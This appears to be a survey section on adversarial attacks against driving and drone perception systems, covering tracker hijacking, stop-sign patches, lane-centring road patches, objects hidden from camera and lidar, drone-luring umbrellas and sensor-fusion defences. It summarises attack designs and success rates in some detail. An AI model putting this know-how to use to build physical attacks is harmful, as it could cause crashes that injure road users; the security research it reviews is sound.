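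*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) assumed that a tracker drops a track after 60 missed frames, because earlier tracking research had recommended keeping tracks for two seconds of video. It concluded that an attack needs a success rate of at least 98%, since 59/60 is 98.3%. This understates the requirement, because at 98.3% per frame the chance of 60 misses in a row is only 36%. An even chance requires 98.9%. But many systems drop tracks sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested settings that drop a track after 6 missed frames in Apollo and 5 in Autoware, another open-source driving system.

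As with patterned clothing, real frames are not independent, because conditions barely change from one to the next. The regular dips under emergency lights, which three standard trackers failed to bridge, are one example. Distance also makes misses cluster. Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m, and one pattern, FTE, hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 41% of frames on average. If the frames were independent, any ten consecutive frames would all be misses about once in 7,400 attempts. In fact, YOLOv5 missed the sign in almost no frames between 5 and 20 m but in every frame beyond 35 m, where long runs of misses were therefore certain.

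An attacker may need only a few altered frames, rather than a long run of missed detections. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that hides a car's true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker treats the shift as movement and gives the track a false sideways speed. When the detector finds the car in its real position again, the car may no longer match its old track, and a new track takes H frames to start. In 20 selected clips of street video, the attack needed two or three altered frames on average. With three frames it nearly always worked, while attacks that only removed the box succeeded in at most about 25% of cases.

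The consequences depend on the direction of the shift. With the recommended settings, a car ahead that seems to leave the lane goes missing for 0.2 seconds. A following car at 100 km/h covers less than 6 m in that time, so the gap in detection alone is unlikely to cause a collision. A parked car that seems to move into the lane can remain as a false obstacle for two seconds, long enough to trigger hard braking. Jia and colleagues altered recorded frames digitally and did not test a printed patch.

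### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues then tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car break the law. They put their measured detection rates into the LGSVL driving simulator, along with a common tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In each frame, the software randomly set whether the sign was detected, using the detection rate measured at that distance. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign, although the most successful had hidden it in 71.2% of frames.

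The braking distance explains most of this. A car at speed v that decelerates at a needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², that is 15 m. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected a sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the car had a track of the sign before it needed to brake. Misses further away came too early to matter, and misses closer in came too late.

The 71.2% is also a poor measure of the attack. It is the rate for RP2, the sticker method, against YOLOv2, which did not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Averaged over the same distances, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. FTE's rate against YOLOv5 was 41%, compared with 26% for an unaltered sign. The per-frame rates were high partly because the detectors missed distant signs even without an attack.

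The car's perfect record also depended on hard braking. In a test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues reduced the deceleration to 3.4 m/s², which increased the stopping distance from 20 m to 36 m. The same FTE pattern works well at 36 m, and it made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

They then redesigned the attacks for the whole system, with two changes. Earlier attacks had used expectation over transformation with all apparent sign sizes equally likely. But a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of size is

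$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

A car therefore records nine times as many frames where the sign is about 30 pixels wide as frames where it is about 90, and the new method samples sizes in that proportion. The second change limits the optimisation to distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car must brake.

Sampling sizes this way raised the average violation rate from zero to 20%, limiting the distances raised it to 28%, and doing both raised it to about 70%. Against YOLOv5, the redesigned FTE pattern made the car run the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, even with an extra adjustment. A slower car can brake from about 10 m, where the pattern often failed to hide the sign.

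The same redesign raised the rate of simulated collisions with a pedestrian wearing Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern from 47% to 82%. Both figures probably overstate the danger, because Wang and colleagues pasted the pattern into videos digitally, whereas the printed shirt lost much of its effect beyond a few metres.

All of these attacks were white-box. The simulation treated frames within each 5 m range as independent and had no long-term memory for signs, which three of the four commercial cars in the later road tests had. The 70% is therefore what an attacker could achieve with full knowledge of a system without such memory.

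### Attacks on steering and on the vehicle ahead

To make a car run a stop sign, a pattern has to hide the sign until the car can no longer stop in time. An attack on steering only has to work long enough to push the car out of its lane. Each wrong steering command also changes what the camera records next.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect in OpenPilot's lane centring, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Its Dirty Road Patch is a grey pattern on the road that resembles dirt and bends the lane lines the network detects. An error in one frame has almost no effect, because the steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame, which moves the car no more than 0.3 mm sideways at 45 mph. But if the steering keeps turning at this limit, the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of time, so ten frames can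 move the car about a thousand times as far as one.

The optimisation therefore includes a model of the car's motion. After each simulated frame, it calculates how far the car would have turned and adjusts the next image to match. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time. This took less than 0.91 seconds on average, compared with the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues assume a driver takes to react. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

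They also tested a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph, with cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the software rather than putting a patch on the road, so the test shows how a real car responds to false lines but not how often a patch would produce them. They had tested printed patches only in miniature.

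The car's safety features did little to help. The lane-departure warning relied on the same false lane lines and gave no alert. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes a later test that also ran OpenPilot in LGSVL with a patch on the simulated road. The car moved 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways. It moved less when the planner accounted for the network's uncertainty about the lane.

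A patch can also hide the vehicle directly ahead. In a demonstration in the LGSVL simulator, a patch made to look like an advertisement on the back of a box truck hid the truck from Apollo's detector, and the simulated car drove into it. The attackers had full access to the detector and had collected images of the road beforehand. The back of a truck probably suits this attack better than a road sign, because it has room for a large patch and stays in front of the car until impact. The demonstration reported no success rate, and because it used Apollo's camera-based perception, it doesn't show whether lidar would have prevented the crash.

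### What radar, lidar and cross-checks add

Radar measures distance and closing speed from reflected radio waves. Paint barely affects radar or lidar, so these sensors can reveal a hidden truck or a false distance. But they can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and they generally can't read the number on a speed-limit sign.

Independent measurements matter most for emergency braking, which usually depends on the time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed). A car closing at 9 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead has 2.2 seconds left. If an attack adds 38 m to the measured distance, the system calculates 6.4 seconds and may not brake.

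In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated such errors in OpenPilot, using values from earlier attacks instead of actual patches. Without safety measures, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each measure prevented.

| Safety measure | False distance | False steering path |
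|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with the attacked data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver alone, reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% |

Emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident caused by false distances but hardly helped against false steering, because it isn't designed to keep a car in its lane. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 78% of the steering accidents. When both errors occurred together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. When emergency braking and limits on the car's commands were also active, only about half were prevented. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the braking system overriding the driver.

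The 100% figure is an ideal case, because the simulated sensor was never wrong and the braking system always responded to it. The Camry's real emergency braking was more cautious. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 simulated runs without any attack, so the attacks did not cause every accident.

Comparing data from several sensors can also reveal dazzling. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculated depth in two ways, either from a pair of cameras and a lidar or from two different camera pairs. If the two depth maps disagree over an unusually large area, something has disturbed a sensor. Large simulated spots of glare reduced a detector's average precision for cars from 84.62% to 61.53%, so it helps to know which camera to ignore. With one lidar and n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 disturbed sensors.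 It therefore needs at least three cameras to identify a disturbed sensor, although two cameras and a lidar are enough to detect that there is a problem.

The planner must also decide what to do when sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any single sensor detects an obstacle, a false detection can make the car brake, but if it waits until two sensors agree, hiding an object from one of them is enough to prevent braking.

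### Objects that hide from camera and lidar

Combining sensors works as a defence only if at least one of them remains correct. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this assumption with an object whose shape fools both sensors. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and used software to calculate how to move points on its surface to hide it from the combined system. Each change affected both the laser reflections and the camera image.

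Lidar software made this difficult because it groups measured points into cells and uses quantities such as the average height in each cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing. Cao and colleagues replaced this abrupt boundary with a gradual one, much as a differentiable renderer does at the edge of a car.

The attack succeeded in more than 91% of cases when tested on recorded scenes with several objects and the fusion software from Apollo and Autoware. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A real car's lidar failed to detect a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. However, the physical test with both camera and lidar used a miniature setup, in which both sensors missed the object at 85 to 90% of the 20 positions tested.

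Cao and colleagues designed the attack with full knowledge of the fusion software, though objects made for one fusion method also worked on another about 75% of the time. The attack shows that a single object can fool camera and lidar together, but it did not target radar. Cao and colleagues argue that radar-based emergency braking might still fail, and the Camry test makes this plausible. They did not show that their object defeats it, however, so it remains unclear how well a third kind of sensor would protect the car.

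### Complete drones and small vehicles

Much recent work still relies on recordings or simulation. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies eight simulated camera attacks and three radar attacks to recorded driving data. *AD²* (2026) attacks the cameras of multi-sensor driving software in simulated traffic and counts traffic violations.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small physical robot cars driving at 1 to 2 m/s. Projected false lane lines caused large steering errors without slowing the computer, so monitoring its workload would not reveal the attack. The cars relied on a single camera and had no special defences, so they are a weak substitute for a commercial car.

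The strongest recent test on complete products involves drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the person's box at a constant size. If H is the person's height and Z₀ the starting distance, the box is fH/Z₀ pixels tall. A pattern that shrinks the box to a fraction r of its proper size makes the drone move to a distance Z at which

$$\frac{r f H}{Z} = \frac{fH}{Z_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z = rZ_0$$

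A box half the proper size therefore halves the distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern that shrinks the box on an umbrella. One version has a nested design, so the box shrinks further as the drone approaches and the camera resolves more detail.

In white-box tests, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. With the nested design, the drone came within 0.5 m for both tracking models at all seven starting distances. Without it, the drone never came that close. Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for bringing the drone within 9 m, but the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m, so some runs started within 9 m.

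They then tested umbrellas on a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir X1 without access to the drones' software. The demonstrations ended with the drone captured or crashed. In one flight, the DJI Mini's tracker locked onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone descended while flying forward at 5 m/s. These flights are better evidence of a wrong action than any of the simulations, because commercial drones flew themselves towards the pattern. The results do not carry over directly to cars, which don't usually set their distance by the size of a single bounding box.

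Checking for consistency over time would not necessarily stop the attack. PercepGuard, a defence that tests whether a bounding box moves like the object it supposedly contains, flagged 60.7% of the original attacks. After Xie and colleagues optimised the pattern against this kind of check, the figure fell to 2.8%.

### How the six cases differ

The table compares the attacks in their usual form. The last column gives the test closest to real use, even if the attack worked in only some runs.

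| Case | Assumption exploited | Access and knowledge needed | Duration of the effect | Would people notice? | Most realistic test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | The scene stays within the sensor's range | A light that reaches the lens; no knowledge of the software | While the light is on | Usually, unless it is infrared | Laboratory test of a Mobileye product; accidental glare also featured in Tesla crashes |
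| Coloured light | Colour in the image comes from the object | Knowledge of the camera, and accurate aiming or tracking | Often only seconds | The light perhaps, but not the flicker | Apollo misread a real traffic light from a slow-moving car |
| Stickers on signs | Signs look as they did in training | Access to the sign; a detector to compute against, or only tape | Until someone removes them | Yes, but they can pass for graffiti or damage | A 2016 Tesla began to accelerate towards 85 mph |
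| Patches and clothing | People look as they did in training | Usually full access to a detector | While the pattern faces a nearby camera | Yes, as unusual clothing | Detectors missed people in videos; a related umbrella attracted commercial drones |
| Painted vehicles | Vehicles look as they did in training | One or more detectors, and the vehicle's whole surface | As long as the paint lasts, but it varies with angle | Yes | Printed textures on small model cars |
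| False depth | Each point has one match, or familiar cues give the distance | None for an accidental fence; a depth network for most computed patterns | While the pattern or lights are in view | Usually | A flying DJI drone stopped for a false obstacle |

Attacks designed with more knowledge of the software have not generally produced more realistic results, with the umbrella as the main exception. A piece of tape changed the speed of a commercial car, and two lights stopped a commercial drone. Vehicle textures computed with full access to several detectors have worked only on models of vehicles. The difference is partly practical, because tape is cheaper and safer to test than a full-size painted car in traffic.

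An attack usually has to work for less time to create a false object than to hide a real one, as with the signs that some cars remember. A false obstacle only has to last until the car brakes, whereas a pattern that hides a pedestrian or truck must usually work until braking is too late. Unnecessary braking is usually less dangerous than hitting a pedestrian, but it can cause a rear-end crash.
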